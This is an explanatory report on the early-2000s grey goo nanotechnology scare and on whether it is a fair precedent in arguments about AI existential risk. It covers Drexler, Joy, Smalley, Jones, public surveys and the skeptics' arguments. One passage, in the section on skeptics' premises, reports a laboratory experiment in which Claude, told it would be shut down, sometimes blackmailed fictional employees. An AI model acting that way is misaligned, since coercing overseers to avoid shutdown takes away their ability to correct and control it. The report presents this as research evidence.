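# The Nanotechnology Scare as a Precedent in Debates about AI Risk

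## What the nanotechnology scare was

The nanotechnology scare was a period of public alarm, at its height between 2000 and about 2003, over the possibility that machines too small to see might copy themselves without limit and consume the living world. People called this outcome grey goo. The engineer Eric Drexler described both the technology and its dangers in *Engines of Creation* (1986). The computer scientist Bill Joy then brought the dangers to a wide readership with *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), published in the magazine Wired. A thriller by Michael Crichton and a run of newspaper headlines followed. Nobody has built such a machine, and the alarm faded from 2004.

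Skeptics of AI existential risk (the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future) have since cited grey goo as an earlier predicted technological doomsday that never happened. The strength of the comparison depends a good deal on which technology people feared and how many people actually feared it.

### Drexler's proposal

Drexler began by contrasting two ways of making things. From the flint age to the age of the silicon chip, toolmakers have handled atoms in bulk, chipping, melting and etching them by the trillion. Even a transistor of the mid-1980s contained trillions of atoms. The new technology would handle atoms and molecules individually. Drexler used "molecular technology" and "nanotechnology" interchangeably, since molecules are measured in nanometers, or billionths of a meter. His idea is now usually called molecular nanotechnology.

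Drexler's main evidence that it could work was that cells already do something like it. The ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, joins amino acids in the order specified by a strand of RNA. Every living thing therefore contains programmable molecular machines that build other molecules. Drexler expected biochemists to learn to design new proteins and use them as the motors and bearings of tiny robot arms that could handle single molecules. He acknowledged that designing the proteins would be difficult. In 1986 nobody could predict how a long protein chain would fold, and some biochemists had given up hope of designing proteins any time soon.

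The eventual goal was the assembler, a molecular machine that would build products by moving reactive fragments of molecules into position. Joy, summarizing a later book that Drexler cowrote, listed the promised benefits as cheap solar power, cures for cancer and the common cold, and almost any product at a cost no greater than that of wood. Because one assembler working molecule by molecule makes very little, assemblers in Drexler's original scheme would build more assemblers. This made them replicators, machines able to make working copies of themselves from materials around them. Bacteria are replicators too, and the worry about assemblers started roughly from that similarity.

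Drexler's worry was ecological. Artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the 1980s could outcompete real plants and fill the biosphere with inedible foliage. Tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. These machines would have no intelligence or aims, but would feed and copy themselves better than the organisms around them. The scenario in which such replicators escape control and turn living matter into copies of themselves was called "grey goo". The replicators need not be grey or gooey. The name was meant to convey that they could outcompete living things and still be worth less than a single species of crabgrass.

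*Engines of Creation* was mostly hopeful, and Joy recalled that it had left him calm about the future. When he reread it more than ten years later, he was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers.

### One word for two technologies

By the time the alarm began, "nanotechnology" had acquired a second, much broader meaning. In August 2004 Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* divided the field into three parts. "Incremental" nanotechnology improves ordinary materials by controlling their structure at very small scales, and its products included stain-resistant trousers, better sun creams and reinforced tennis rackets. "Evolutionary" nanotechnology makes small devices that do something, such as sensors, improved lasers and capsules that release a drug where the body needs it. "Radical" nanotechnology was Drexler's goal of machines working with atomic precision.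 In this report, "mainstream nanotechnology" means the incremental and evolutionary kinds, which cover the chemistry, materials science and electronics of the nanoscale.

Governments mostly funded mainstream nanotechnology. In 2000, President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates research across US federal agencies. Its budget for fiscal 2004 was $961 million, and governments worldwide were investing more than $3.5 billion that year, according to Physics Today's *Scholars Probe Nanotechnology's Promise and Its Potential Problems* (2004). Drexler complained to the magazine that the mainstream had rejected the original goal, and that young researchers were hearing that work on molecular manufacturing would threaten their careers. Some of the boom was relabeling. In *A Map of the Nanoworld*, a survey of who was talking about the field and how, Munshi, Kurian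 and colleagues noted that scientists had learned to align their work with fashionable terms, and that advances that would have come anyway were now being called nanotechnology.

The shared word caused confusion. Someone who read that nanotechnology might consume the biosphere, and then that governments were spending billions on nanotechnology, could reasonably conclude that governments were paying for grey goo. They were mostly paying for better materials and smaller electronics. The shared word can also mislead people in hindsight, by making the uneventful arrival of nanotechnology products look like evidence that the fear was foolish. *Nanotechnology and Synthetic Biology* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2009) reported that more than 1,000 such products were on sale by 2009. But a tennis racket with carbon nanotubes in it contains no machine that copies itself, so its safety record has no bearing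 on replicators.

### What Joy feared

Bill Joy was an unlikely person to sound an alarm. He was a cofounder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, and had earlier written much of the Berkeley version of Unix. Joy dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar and heard him argue that people would soon merge with robots or become them. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, which included a passage about people gradually becoming so dependent on machines that switching them off would amount to suicide. Its author turned out to be Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but could not dismiss his reasoning. He turned next to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robots to displace humans as a superior competitor displaces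 an older species.

Joy's essay, the most famous document of the nanotechnology scare, opens with intelligent machines. Grey goo appears only about halfway through and takes up a few paragraphs. Joy wrote about three technologies, genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he abbreviated to GNR. He feared that genetic engineering could lead to an artificial plague, released by accident or on purpose, and that nanotechnology could destroy the biosphere, possibly through a simple laboratory accident. He thought robotics, in which he included machine intelligence, might produce a new species that replaced ours.

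The three shared a capacity for self-replication, which for Joy set them apart from nuclear weapons. A bomb explodes once, but "one bot can become many", so a single mistake could grow. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials, closely guarded information and, at least at first, the resources of a state. Joy thought that GNR would require little beyond knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups and even individuals. Government laboratories had developed the weapons of the twentieth century largely for military ends, but he worried that companies were developing GNR for profit and that its civilian and military uses were hard to separate.

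The argument from self-replication fits some of the three technologies better than others. Germs already copy themselves, and Drexler's assemblers would do so by design. Joy asserted that once an intelligent robot exists, "it is only a small step to a robot species", but he did not describe the step.

Joy had raised the ethics of nanotechnology at a conference in 1989, but physicists then persuaded him that it might not work, or not soon, and he turned to other things. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as parts of a circuit, had become practical. Joy concluded that computers would keep improving for another 30 years. By 2030 they would be about a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and an intelligent robot might then be possible. He also concluded that the breakthrough to assemblers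 was "quite likely within the next 20 years", or by about 2020.

The forecast about computers extended a trend that had held for decades, but the one about assemblers had much less support. Joy linked molecular circuits to assemblers largely on financial grounds. He expected the circuits to be lucrative and their success to draw investment into every branch of nanotechnology. That is a reason to expect more research, but it gives little reason to expect a working assembler by any particular date.

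Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He had considered and rejected two alternatives. Leaving Earth would not help the people who stayed behind, and the danger might follow those who left. Drexler had suggested an active shield, an immune system for the biosphere that would find and destroy stray replicators, but Joy objected that the shield could itself attack the biosphere, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. His model for relinquishment was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, together with the international conventions on biological weapons of 1972 and chemical weapons of 1993. He granted that checking compliance would mean inspecting commercial work on an unprecedented scale, with some loss of privacy and trade secrets.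 He also wanted scientists to adopt a strong code of conduct and to blow the whistle when necessary. He did not say which experiments should stop, and his proposal was more a plea for discussion than a policy.

### Rise and fading

The main events fit in a short list.

- 1986: Drexler publishes *Engines of Creation*, and he and Christine Peterson found the Foresight Institute to prepare society for the technology.
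- April 2000: Wired prints Joy's essay.
- September 2000: the US National Science Foundation holds a workshop on the effects of nanotechnology on society, which, as Munshi and colleagues recount, dismisses the idea that the radical kind will emerge in the near term.
- 2002: Michael Crichton publishes *Prey*, a novel in which swarms of tiny, evolving robots attack people.
- 2003: remarks by Prince Charles lead to what a contributor to Physics World called "banner headlines" about grey goo, and the British government commissions an inquiry into nanotechnology.
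- June 2004: Drexler and a coauthor, Chris Phoenix, publish an article that, in the words of University of Toronto Magazine, "consigned" grey goo to myth.
- July 2004: the British inquiry reports. The summary that accompanied Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004) calls for immediate research on how nanoparticles affect health and the environment.

In the few years after 2004, the debate about nanotechnology shifted to whether very fine particles and carbon nanotubes, which were already in factories and shops, are toxic. The ETC Group, a Canadian organization that monitors new technologies, had raised this concern during the scare, when it called for a moratorium on engineered nanoparticles until safety standards were in place.

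### How far the fear spread

The scare hardly spread among scientists. Physics Today reported in June 2004 that grey goo had drawn more attention in the popular press than any other concern about nanotechnology, and that scientists widely dismissed it. "No one with half a brain takes that seriously," said Stanley Williams, who directed quantum science research at Hewlett-Packard. In November 2003, the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* had described a workshop at which many participants thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. Their agreement carries some weight because these people knew the field, but they also had an interest in the matter. Williams told Physics Today that the biggest danger facing nanotechnology was the public turning against it.

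Officials and investors shared that second worry. According to *Public Perception*, a document from the NISE Network of American science museums, researchers and their backers in government and industry were seriously concerned that fears of runaway machines could undermine public support. Vicki Colvin, who directed a nanotechnology research center at Rice University, pointed in Physics Today to genetically modified crops, whose developers had belittled people's concerns and suffered for it. A good part of the official attention to grey goo therefore came from concern about what the public might come to believe.

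The surveys suggest that the public believed very little of the scare and that most people had not heard of nanotechnology. Times Higher Education's *UK public opinion survey reveals nanotechnology's small profile* (2004) reported a British poll in which 29 percent of people said they had heard of nanotechnology and 19 percent could offer a definition, right or wrong. Of those who offered one, 68 percent thought nanotechnology would make things better. Nick Pidgeon, a member of the British inquiry's working group, found the optimism a little surprising, given the media stories about grey goo.

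American results from the same year look similar. The Foresight Institute's *U.S. Public Sensible About Nanotechnology* (2004) reports a telephone survey that asked 1,536 adults which of five risks it was most important to avoid.

| Risk most important to avoid | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Loss of privacy to surveillance | 32% |
| A nanotechnology arms race | 24% |
| Nanoparticles building up in the body | 19% |
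| Economic disruption and lost jobs | 14% |
| Uncontrolled spread of self-replicating nanobots | 12% |

A forced choice like this understates belief, because a person can fear nanobots but fear surveillance more. A second survey, included in a review of 20 studies in Flagg's *Nanotechnology and the Public* (2005), provides a better measure. It asked Americans whether nanotechnology "may lead to" the uncontrollable spread of tiny self-replicating robots. Only 16 percent accepted even this weak claim. The novel *Prey* also seems to have made little difference. About 8 percent of respondents in the larger survey had read or discussed it, and exposure to it did not predict how they weighed risks against benefits.

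Nobody seems to have run a comparable poll when the headlines peaked in 2003, so a brief spike in fear could have gone unrecorded. The closest thing to an early measurement is a 2001 internet survey of 3,909 people. Fewer than one in ten agreed with the line that introduced Joy's essay, which said that the new technologies were threatening to make humans an endangered species. But the respondents had volunteered for a web survey about technology, so they may well have liked technology more than most people did.

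Even with that allowance, the scare never became a mass fear. The press covered it heavily, and it preoccupied people whose funding depended on public goodwill, but the judgment of Physics World that grey goo set off much of the public's doubt about nanotechnology is hard to accept. Greater public knowledge does not explain why the scare faded. In 2009 Pew Charitable Trusts found that 30 percent of American adults had heard a lot or some about nanotechnology, the same as in 2006.

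## The skeptics' argument and its premises

People who doubt that AI could end humanity sometimes mention grey goo, usually in a sentence or two, as a sign that the world has heard this sort of warning before. Spelled out, their argument is roughly as follows.

1. Serious people raised the alarm about grey goo.
2. The alarm proved unfounded.
3. The alarm about AI is like it in the respects that matter.
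4. So the alarm about AI deserves less belief.

The conclusion of this precedent argument is only that people should lower whatever probability they initially gave to AI being dangerous. Someone can therefore accept all four lines and still think AI quite dangerous.

The premise that serious people raised the alarm about nanotechnology is easy to grant, though most scientists in the field dismissed the warnings. The columnist Marie Boran, who thinks the AI alarm is overblown, concedes in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* (2026) that the loudest warnings now come from the people building AI, and calls this new. The nanotechnology scare is a weaker precedent for AI because some of the AI field's leaders are raising the alarm themselves.

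"Unfounded" may mean that Drexler's replicators could never have worked, which is a claim about physics and chemistry, or only that none has appeared. The evidence for the second, weaker claim is overwhelming. *Nanotechnology* (1995), a page in an online notebook, was written by someone whom *Engines of Creation* had won over around 1990. In reflections added in July 2026, the same writer says that molecular technology exists and keeps improving, but has "very much not developed along Drexlerian lines". Even researchers whom Drexler inspired ended up doing something closer to wet chemistry than to clockwork. The stronger claim depends on whether a machine could place atoms one at a time, which Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley disputed in the early 2000s. The difference matters because the warning was about what replicators would do if somebody built them, and the fact that none exist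 cannot settle that question.

Most of the disagreement is about how closely AI resembles nanotechnology. The obvious difference is that AI arrived and molecular nanotechnology did not. In 2005 Kurzweil expected full molecular nanotechnology around 2025 and superhuman AI in 2029. The physicist Richard Jones recalls both dates in *The slow road to digital matter*. He writes that people can disagree about whether today's AI will lead to superhuman AI, but that nobody can doubt its huge progress.

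A skeptic can reasonably reply that mainstream nanotechnology also arrived and works well, and that only the dangerous kind was never built. Perhaps AI that writes code and proves theorems is like the reinforced tennis racket, a real product with no bearing on the fear. But the AI that people fear would be a more capable version of the AI they already use, whereas a better tennis racket is not a step toward a replicator. The most direct evidence about the comparison is therefore whether existing AI systems show early forms of the feared behavior. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, reports some in *The Adolescence of Technology*. When Anthropic's researchers told its model Claude in a laboratory experiment that it was going to be shut down, Claude sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. Critics call such experiments artificial,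 but Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion requires a rule for how much one case should change a belief about another. That depends on the reference class, the set of past cases grouped with a new case to estimate its probability. One false alarm is weak evidence, but a long list of past alarms provides stronger evidence if it includes those that turned out to be right.

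### Ball's comparison

Philip Ball, a science writer and for many years an editor at the journal Nature, draws the comparison most directly in *Techno-pipe dreams*, an essay for the magazine Aeon. He opens with Joy and finds Joy's concerns remarkably similar to those that some leaders in Silicon Valley now voice about AI. At the end of the twentieth century, he recalls, AI did not seem to be getting very far, and nanotechnology was the technology from which people expected both utopia and ruin. Grey goo was then "the golem that, like 'superintelligent AI' today, might bring about our hubristic downfall". (The golem of Jewish legend is a clay figure brought to life, which in some tellings runs out of its maker's control.)

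That comparison concerns the cultural role of each fear. Grey goo and superintelligent AI both fit the old story of a creation that punishes its makers for their pride, and the fears may owe some of their appeal to that story. This is a reason to examine the evidence for them more closely, but it does not affect whether either danger is possible, since real dangers can fit old stories too.

Joy's essay is also an awkward precedent. Ball acknowledges that sentient robots were part of what had spooked Joy, but takes nanotechnology to be the main worry, because Joy thought it might soon make such robots possible. This is a fair account of why Joy wrote when he did, but it means that his essay was partly an early warning about AI. Skeptics who want an independent false alarm to judge today's warnings against cannot use that part, because whether it was false is the question in dispute. They can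 use only the short passages on grey goo.

Ball criticizes the promises made for nanotechnology as well as the fears about it. The essay's subtitle urges readers not to be "tricked again by Silicon Valley's magical thinking". Joy had learned from Kurzweil that Drexler's machines might let people merge with computers and live forever. Kurzweil later wrote that in the 2020s nanotechnology would be making almost any physical product from cheap raw materials. Ball treats the promises and the fears together because both depended on Drexler's machines working.

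It is harder to say the same of AI, as Ball's own later writing shows. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. A computer checked the proof, which ran to 17 million lines of code. In *A New Age of Mathematics Has Arrived* (2026), Ball calls this a milestone, and not only in the history of mathematics. He doubts that it means machines are about to solve every scientific problem, because somebody still has to interpret a proof and explain why it matters. A person can consistently hold that a technology achieves remarkable things and also attracts fantasies, but this differs from the skeptics' position on nanobots, which never achieved anything.

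### Four arguments from one history

Writers who cite nanotechnology against AI doom or AI hype make at least four different arguments, and evidence against one often does not refute the others.

Boran's column is the plainest example of induction from past false alarms. Boran begins with "Grey goo! Frankenfoods! Killer bots!" and says that any new technology brings an overblown panic. Boran also cites 1940s newspapers that called the first electronic computers a "controlled monster" that might soon take control, and Victorians who thought that cycling would drive women mad. Boran ends by predicting that in 30 years somebody will be writing about the Great AI Panic of the 2020s.

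These cases are not equally strong evidence. Women took up cycling without going insane, and people have eaten genetically modified food for decades, so experience has tested those fears, but it has not tested the fear of grey goo. The fear that computers might take control is an earlier version of the AI alarm, so counting it as a false alarm assumes what the skeptics are trying to prove. The list also omits warnings that proved right, such as doctors' warnings about leaded gasoline in the 1920s.

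Boran's theory of why such panics happen draws on George Gaskell of the London School of Economics, who found that the volume of media coverage predicted public fear better than the underlying risk did. Grey goo fits this theory poorly, since the press covered it heavily and few people came to fear it. Even a correct theory of how a fear spreads among the public cannot show whether the people who first voiced it had good reasons.

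A second argument concerns the forecasters' track record. If the people who expected nanotechnology to transform or destroy the world now expect the same of AI, their earlier mistake counts against them. Jones discusses this shared outlook in *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, which is about a book by the science writer Adam Becker. Track records are good evidence when they are complete. Kurzweil's is mixed, because his nanotechnology forecast failed but his AI forecast has come much closer to being on schedule. A reader who discounted his AI forecast because of the nanotechnology one would have been badly surprised.

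The distraction argument is that talk of a far-off catastrophe draws attention and money away from harms happening now. Ball makes it in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), and in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* he describes the doom story as one that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. The argument doesn't depend on a forecast, because the talk could have this effect even if the catastrophe were real. It is mainly about priorities, so grey goo's failure to appear adds little to it.

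### Broken promises

The remaining argument is about hype. Gizmodo's *Remember when nanotech was the next big thing* quotes the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, who said in the mid-2000s that historians would consider the coming age of nanotechnology as momentous as the Industrial Revolution. The article comments that this sounds a lot like how people talk about AI now.

A 2026 essay, *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, makes the comparison more carefully. Its author majored in nanotechnology in India in the early 2010s and at first sided with Drexler, but slowly conceded that Smalley had a point. The promises of the time were large. When Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, he spoke of teardrop-sized molecular computers that would match the fastest supercomputers. In 2002 the US standards agency, NIST, projected a nanotechnology market of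 more than $1 trillion by 2015.

The author calls the public picture of a technology its "metaphor" and compares it to a storefront, with the real work going on behind it. Nanotechnology's metaphor was Drexler's assembler. Its best-known image dates from 1989, when two IBM researchers spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. The image made building things atom by atom seem imminent, but it had taken 22 hours to produce, at four degrees above absolute zero.

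Most of what succeeded instead was chemistry. Quantum dots, crystals a few nanometers across whose color depends on their size, went into television screens. Tiny capsules of fat carried the active ingredient of the mRNA vaccines against Covid. The author also counts the shrinking of transistors on silicon chips, which is generous, since chipmakers had been shrinking them for decades before anyone announced a national initiative. The other two examples are enough to support the main point, that the science was progressing well but the public had the wrong picture of it, which the author calls "a failure of metaphor".

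Nanotechnology could survive this because its science did not depend on its image. A company that sold quantum-dot televisions did not need customers to believe in nanobots, and it could drop the word "nano" when it became awkward. Public funding was also long-term. By the highest estimate, the US initiative has received a little over $45 billion since 2001.

The author thinks AI is in a worse position than nanotechnology was. The field's name has evoked a thinking machine since the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, so the field cannot easily drop the idea. The chatbots that impress people are also the products that companies sell. Funding for AI is mostly private and at least ten times larger than it was for nanotechnology. If the public stopped believing in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, the author would expect the companies' valuations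 to fall sharply.

The author states that the essay does not predict that AI will fail, and considers AI already useful. The essay does not discuss extinction. A skeptic who cites it against AI existential risk is therefore applying a conclusion about investors and public belief to a different question. This works only if the failure of AI's promises would also remove the danger. It did for grey goo, because the promises and the danger depended on the same machine. But the essay's main finding is that a technology can succeed in ways nobody advertised, and the later worry about nanoparticles suggests that hazards can also arise in such ways.

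### Nanotechnology inside the AI scenarios

Some skeptics mention nanotechnology for the more direct reason that it appears in the AI scenarios themselves. In his conference talk *Intelligence is not Enough* (2023), Bryan Cantrill, a founder of the computer company Oxide, went through the ways people imagine AI killing everyone, which were nuclear weapons, a new bioweapon and molecular nanotechnology. "This again!" he said of the last. As a young technologist, he had read an entire book on the subject before realizing that nobody had built any of it.

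The social critic Émile Torres has objected along the same lines to "diamondoid bacteria", hypothetical microbe-sized machines of diamond-like material that an AI might use as a weapon. According to *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, Torres called the idea "patently ridiculous" and treated it as a reason to dismiss AI risk. The post examines how far nanoscale research had come and what obstacles an AI would have to overcome.

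This argument does not need the premise that the two cases are alike. If an AI catastrophe required molecular nanotechnology, every doubt about the technology would also be a doubt about the catastrophe, but few accounts of the risk require it. Ruling out nanobots removes one way a disaster could happen, and the others have to be argued about separately.

Cantrill thought a new bioweapon would be much harder to make than people suppose. He also doubted that a very intelligent program could engineer any such weapon, because building Oxide's first computer had taught him that engineering depends on more than intelligence. At one stage the processor kept resetting itself after 1.25 seconds, though the manufacturer's testing tool correctly showed that the power supply was excellent. After weeks of nearly blind experiments, the engineers found that the voltage regulator was setting the right voltage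 but not sending the message to confirm it, so the processor timed out and reset. Cantrill credited teamwork, stubbornness and curiosity for the solution, and said that in such cases the documentation would have misled any mind that reasoned from it alone.

The story is good evidence that nobody can design a complicated machine purely by thinking. It is weaker evidence about a system that can run tests, read the results and try again, which is how Oxide's engineers found the fault. Amodei's definition of "powerful AI" includes directing experiments and controlling laboratory equipment. Cantrill also joked that AI has no arms or legs. Amodei's answer to that objection is that people already do plenty of work for others they have never met.

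### Joy as a warning that still stands

The skeptics' opponents cite the same history, in one case to make a point about governance without taking a position on whether the alarm was sound. In The Conversation's *Navigating the risks and benefits of AI*, scholars of innovation note that nanotechnology "even carried its own existential risk" in grey goo. They doubt that people in AI are applying what the nanotechnology field learned about involving outsiders in its decisions.

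Amodei goes further and cites Joy in support of his own argument. In his essay, published on January 26, 2026, the section on misuse takes its title, "A surprising and terrible empowerment", from Joy's essay and quotes at length Joy's passage on mass destruction by individuals. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended Amodei's essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

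Amodei's argument from there is about people misusing AI, not about runaway machines. Mass killing takes both motive and ability, and the two seldom occur together. A person able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose, while the disturbed loner who might want to do it lacks the skill. Amodei names as exceptions Kaczynski (the Unabomber) and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. An AI that could guide anyone through making a biological weapon would give the loner the skill. Amodei worries about this more in biology than in any other field.

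Amodei criticizes people who think about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way", and he rejects the claim that AI will inevitably seize power as a vague argument that its holders mistake for proof. Ball holds similar views on those points, but the two disagree about what Joy got wrong. Amodei thinks Joy's fear about individuals still holds despite the failure of the grey goo scenario, because that fear never depended on replicators.

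A skeptic can still point out that this warning, too, is more than 25 years old, and that no lone attacker has yet released an engineered plague. Amodei largely accepts the point about the past. By his account, even the most capable past attackers could not make or obtain a contagious agent, and building such a weapon still takes enormous expertise, although advances in molecular biology have since made it easier. He claims that AI could soon supply that expertise.

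## Whether the alarm was false or never tested

Nobody has built a replicator, but a feared technology can fail to appear for at least five reasons, and some of them reflect much better than others on the people who gave the warning.

- It is impossible. The warning was then false from the start.
- It is possible but has so far been too hard to build. Nobody has then tested the warning.
- Nobody has a reason to build it. The warning may then be right about what the thing would do and wrong about the chance of its ever existing.
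- Somebody prevented it, for example by banning the research or refusing to pay for it. The warning may then have done its job.
- It is only late. The warning then still stands.

Several of these can be true at once, since a machine can be both very hard to build and not worth building. When a technology hasn't arrived, we can't tell from its absence whether it is late or too hard to build.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

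The best-known argument that Drexler's robots were impossible came from Richard Smalley, who won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery of fullerenes, a family of carbon molecules. In September 2001 he published *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* in Scientific American. The text below the title contained the question of how soon the world would see these robots and the reply "The simple answer is never".

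Smalley had two objections. A chemical reaction involves several atoms at once, so a machine would need several fingers to control it, and fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that had bonded to a finger would be hard to release.

Drexler replied in an open letter. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced it to the readers of Chemical & Engineering News, along with three further letters between the two men. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. He said an assembler would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay in place because they are already bonded to their neighbors. It would build things without fingers, as enzymes and ribosomes do.

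Smalley agreed that enzymes do precise chemistry, but asked where a nanobot would get them. The enzymes we know work in water, so a machine that relied on them could make only things that are stable in water. That rules out crystals of silicon, steel, titanium and most of the other materials of modern technology. If Drexler meant something like an enzyme that works without water, he was counting on "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries".

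Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and mechanical arms would control where molecules met, preventing most unwanted reactions. He calculated that well-chosen reactions could run about a million times a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer. Smalley, unconvinced, wrote that pushing two molecules together does cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, much as pushing a boy and a girl together does not make them fall in love. He expected only "a very, very short list" of reactions to work reliably.

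Drexler's second letter undercut some of the argument he had made in the first. Ribosomes prove that molecular machines can build other molecular machines in water, but they are much weaker evidence about dry machines made of diamond. Smalley, however, did not show that such machines were impossible. He had seen no convincing design, and he took Drexler's failure to supply one as an implicit admission that the idea could not work, but a missing design leaves the matter unproved. Drexler had already quoted Smalley's own remark that scientists who call something impossible are probably wrong. Smalley also had a motive to be firm because, as Baum noted, he believed that talk of the dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology.

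His point about water weakens the case for grey goo more than the case for Drexler's factories. Replicators can work in water, as bacteria do. But a water-based machine would share many of the weaknesses of living things, and it is not obvious why it would outcompete bacteria, which have evolved for billions of years. A dry machine might have the advantages Drexler imagined, but nobody knows how to make one.

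### Jones's six problems

Richard Jones's *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, a mid-2000s post on his blog Soft Machines, listed six weak points in Drexler's scheme and suggested research that might settle each.

Half of the list was about whether the parts would behave as designed. Drexler's gears and bearings are small clusters of atoms with strained bonds and a lot of surface, and real surfaces tend to rearrange themselves in ways that simple models do not predict. Some tiny diamond clusters, for instance, end up with a coat resembling graphite. Heat also makes everything at this scale wobble, including the mountings meant to hold the parts steady, so an engineer cannot count on a close fit. Where Jones could compare Drexler's friction estimates with detailed simulations, the estimates were much too low. More friction produces more heat, which makes both of the other problems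 worse.

The remaining problems concerned the whole machine. Drexler had sketched an ingenious electric motor, but nobody had worked it out atom by atom. The machinery would need an extreme vacuum, because stray molecules would stick to it and ruin it, yet it would also have to take in raw materials and deliver products. Finally, nobody had a convincing route from existing tools to the first working system. Robert Freitas, one of the technology's advocates, wanted to start with scanning probe microscopes, which use a very fine tip to image and move single atoms. Drexler preferred to start with soft, protein-like machines in water and switch to diamond later. Jones could not see how anyone would make that switch, because the two kinds of machine need incompatible surroundings and follow incompatible design principles.

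Jones did not present any of this as proof that the technology was impossible. In the comments under the post, he imagined refereeing a $50 million proposal to develop it. He wrote that he would reject the proposal but award $2 million for preliminary studies and ask the applicants to come back in two years.

The vacuum problem, like Smalley's point about water, is a bigger obstacle for grey goo than for a factory. A factory's owners can supply it with purified chemicals, but a runaway replicator would have to use leaves and soil as raw material while keeping water and oxygen out of its machinery.

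The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a committee review of the US nanotechnology program, also left the question open. It found that the theoretical arguments for molecular manufacturing used accepted science but that many of the key ideas had no experimental support. It concluded that the speed, error rate and efficiency of such manufacturing "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket, which engineers later made possible, and to studies at the time of space elevators, which nobody has yet built.

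### A replicator that nobody needs

By this time Drexler had lost interest in free-roaming replicators. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, the research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* in the journal *Nanotechnology*. They argued that molecular manufacturing did not need the self-copying assemblers Drexler had described in 1986.

The press release *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) describes the alternative as a factory with many simple robot arms in fixed positions, rather than a swarm of tiny robots that each carry everything they need to reproduce. An arm removed from the factory would be inert. The factory would be about as mobile as a desktop printer and would need a supply of purified raw materials. It could still make more factories, as Drexler had told Smalley, so production could grow very quickly.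 But people would have to supply and run each new factory, and none could sustain itself on materials from its surroundings.

A runaway replicator would be far harder to build. It would have to carry complete instructions for building itself, equipment for turning biomass into parts, and a means of moving around, all in one tiny body with no built-in limit on copying. Phoenix said that this could come only from "a deliberate and difficult engineering process", not from an accident. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, an article for Times Higher Education, Drexler (2004) accepted that physical law does not forbid runaway replication. But he thought nobody had an incentive to do the engineering, and called the scenario "an obsolete distraction".

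Four years later, in a short comment titled *No gooey nonsense*, Drexler (2008) wrote that the statements in his first book that gave rise to the scenario were obsolete within a few years, and pointed readers to *Nanosystems*, his technical book of 1992. If so, Joy was worrying in 2000 about a design that its inventor had dropped eight years earlier, and Joy's fear of a laboratory accident looks weak. This is better evidence that the alarm was unfounded than anything in the dispute with Smalley.

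A lack of commercial incentive does not stop someone who wants to do harm, and Joy was at least as worried about malicious individuals as about accidents. Phoenix and Drexler themselves ranked deliberate abuse as the main concern, though they chiefly had in mind non-replicating weapons, which a molecular factory could produce in enormous quantities. Their argument also relied on a prediction about which of two machines people would choose to build, when neither existed. And Drexler wanted the subject closed, because he believed that fear of grey goo had held back research.

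### Molecular nanotechnology in 2026

Two decades after listing six problems, Jones sees "close to zero progress" toward Drexler's version of nanotechnology and not much toward solving those problems. He also cautions in *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life* against calling anything impossible unless a law of nature prohibits it.

Recent experiments at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, make "close to zero" seem slightly harsh. Its researchers include Freitas and Ralph Merkle, another longtime advocate of Drexler's program. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam et al., 2025) introduced a method that reverses the microscope's usual arrangement. Molecules standing on a surface serve as the tip, and the building takes place on a flat silicon chip above them. The same molecules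 can both image the chip and transfer atoms to it.

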